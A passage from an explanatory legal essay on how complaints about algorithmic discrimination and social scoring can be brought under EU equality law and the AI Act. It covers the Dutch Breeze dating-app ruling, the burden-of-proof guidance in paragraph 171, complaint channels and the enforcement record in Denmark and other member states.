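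The Institute answered in September 2023 that Breeze was allowed, and in fact obliged, to prevent the effect. It ruled out direct discrimination because the algorithm had no access to photographs or data on ethnicity. It found indirect discrimination because the algorithm learned from users' likes and showed popular profiles more often. Most of Breeze's users were light-skinned and, Breeze assumed, tended to prefer people of their own ethnicity.

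The Institute relied heavily on that assumption but cited no research for it. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) points out this omission, but also cites studies from the United States and Europe that support the assumption. Breeze told the Institute that it did not know exactly how its algorithm calculated a match. Breeze also offered no justification for the effect, so the Institute did not decide whether the discrimination was illegal.

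An outsider would have had trouble bringing the same case. Breeze charges for each match and then prompts both people to arrange a date, from which they can't easily withdraw. Testing it with fake accounts would therefore cost money and leave real users waiting for dates who never arrive. The Institute also accepted Breeze's account of facts that a complainant would have had to establish and Breeze could have contested. The case is good evidence that existing equality law applies to self-learning systems, but it shows little about how much proof a complainant would need.

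Regulators outside equality law have reached similar results without a formal presumption, by using outside findings as a reason to investigate. A survey of defence lawyers helped prompt the official figures on Dutch student grants, and recordings of an app very probably led inspectors to some of the conduct for which Foodinho was fined. The *SCHUFA* judgment helped people in another way, by establishing when a score counts as a decision that the company behind it must explain.

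### Paragraph 171 and the burden of proof

The AI Act has no rule like the one that decided the Meta cases. The nearest equivalent is paragraph 171 of the Commission's guidelines on banned practices. It states that if an authority checks a system for social scoring, the provider and deployer are responsible for showing that the practice is justified.

This division of labour is sensible because the company knows why it collected a tenant's late-night movements and what it hoped to predict from them, and the tenant does not. A landlord who can't give a legitimate purpose for using those movements will find it hard to argue that the treatment was justified. The paragraph will probably help less with the earlier elements, such as whether the landlord used an AI system or a fixed list of points, because a company can dispute those without justifying anything.

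But paragraph 171 is guidance, and it differs from the presumption in equality law in three ways. The Commission wrote it alone and no court is bound by it, whereas parliaments and governments enacted the presumption and national courts must apply it. The equality directives also state what triggers the presumption, while Article 5 of the AI Act contains no rule on proof. Finally, the paragraph concerns checks by authorities, so a person who sues a landlord for damages can't invoke it as a rule of evidence.

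The size of the fines makes a court less likely to read such a rule into the Act. A company that breaches the ban on social scoring can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Penalties that severe trigger safeguards close to those of criminal law, including the presumption of innocence. A company fined merely for failing to justify itself would have a good argument on appeal that the authority had never proved a breach. There is similar caution in the equality directives, which exempt criminal cases from the shift in the burden of proof.

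An authority can act against a company that stalls. The Act provides for separate fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. An authority may also draw ordinary conclusions from a poor explanation, as any fact-finder can.

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have strengthened the position of people claiming damages. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025, the month the AI Act's bans took effect, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Anyone who can connect a score with a protected trait therefore has good reason to bring an equality claim alongside a complaint under the AI Act.

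### Who can complain, and to whom

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant need not be a victim, so an auditor, a union or a newspaper can complain. This right has applied since 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the ban on social scoring took effect. Authorities must take complaints into account in their work, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, someone who gets no answer from a data protection authority can take the authority to court.

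Which regulator handles a complaint depends on the system. Complaints about a landlord, an insurer or a welfare office go to a national authority. According to PPC Land, the Commission's AI Office has had sole charge of AI systems that form part of very large platforms and search engines since the amendments of July 2026. A complaint that Facebook's advertising algorithm scores people would therefore go to the AI Office, although advertisers who use it remain under their national regulators.

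Complainants using the AI Office's online form must describe the breach in detail and name the country where it happened. The Office may pass a complaint to a national authority or a body that protects fundamental rights, if the complainant agrees. It will not deal with breaches of other laws, so Global Witness would have had to bring its discrimination claim elsewhere.

Complainants must also give their names, so an auditor who broke a platform's terms of service by running fake accounts would be disclosing this to an authority under her own name. Only people with a professional connection to a provider, such as its employees, can report anonymously through a separate channel. An employee could also supply information that outside tests can't, such as the name of the database a score takes its data from.

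### What the authorities can demand

The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists access to providers' documentation, data sets and source code among the authorities' powers. The authorities can also monitor systems remotely, order corrective measures and impose penalties.

As adopted in 2024, the Act gives authorities access to the source code of high-risk systems only on a reasoned request, and only if testing and the provider's documents have proved insufficient. The provision is for checking whether such systems meet their technical requirements, so an authority investigating a banned practice might have to rely on its more general powers to demand information. Even an official inspector may therefore begin by testing the system, much as an outsider does, but with access to the provider's documents.

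Denmark has written some of these powers into national law. A draft that the Danish parliament, Folketinget, published in 2024 would have let the authority demand any information it considered necessary, including information needed to decide whether a case was within its remit. That would help when it is unclear whether a system counts as AI. The Danish law in the official database Retsinformation also allows a temporary ban on supplying a system that may pose a risk, for as long as the authority needs to examine it.

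### The enforcement record

Many countries were slow to name authorities that could use such powers. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and a single point of contact. In March 2026, the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. The Commission's web page marks three of its eight entries, for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting final adoption.

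The list understates what some countries have done. It omits Denmark, which has divided up supervision of the bans. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* explains that the agency supervises most of them, including the ban on social scoring, while the data protection authority handles two others. The agency that invented the example of the landlord and the party room would therefore also examine a real landlord, or the fraud controls that Amnesty alleges amount to social scoring.

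Even Denmark had not decided who would supervise the Act's transparency rules when they took effect in August 2026, because a bill on the subject had lapsed with the March election. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) quotes the chair of the Danish data ethics council, who objected that someone who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The Act's ban on social scoring did have a supervisor, so complaints about it should not have met the same obstacle.

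In September 2026 the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced that it had finished its first inspections on banned practices (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Telemarketing was among the sectors it inspected. That choice would fit other bans in its remit at least as well as the ban on social scoring. One example is the ban on using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, since call centres can buy software that analyses voices. The inspections show that an authority can look for banned practices sector by sector without waiting for a victim. An outside audit that found a suspicious pattern in one industry could help the authority choose which sector to inspect next.

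No authority appears to have acted against social scoring under the AI Act by early December 2026. Future of Privacy Forum had found no such action in March. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of enforcement. An authority could be investigating a social scoring complaint without having announced it, especially since the right to complain was only four months old. Until an authority publishes a decision, nobody can know how much outside evidence it takes to open a case under the ban, or whether authorities will hold companies to paragraph 171.
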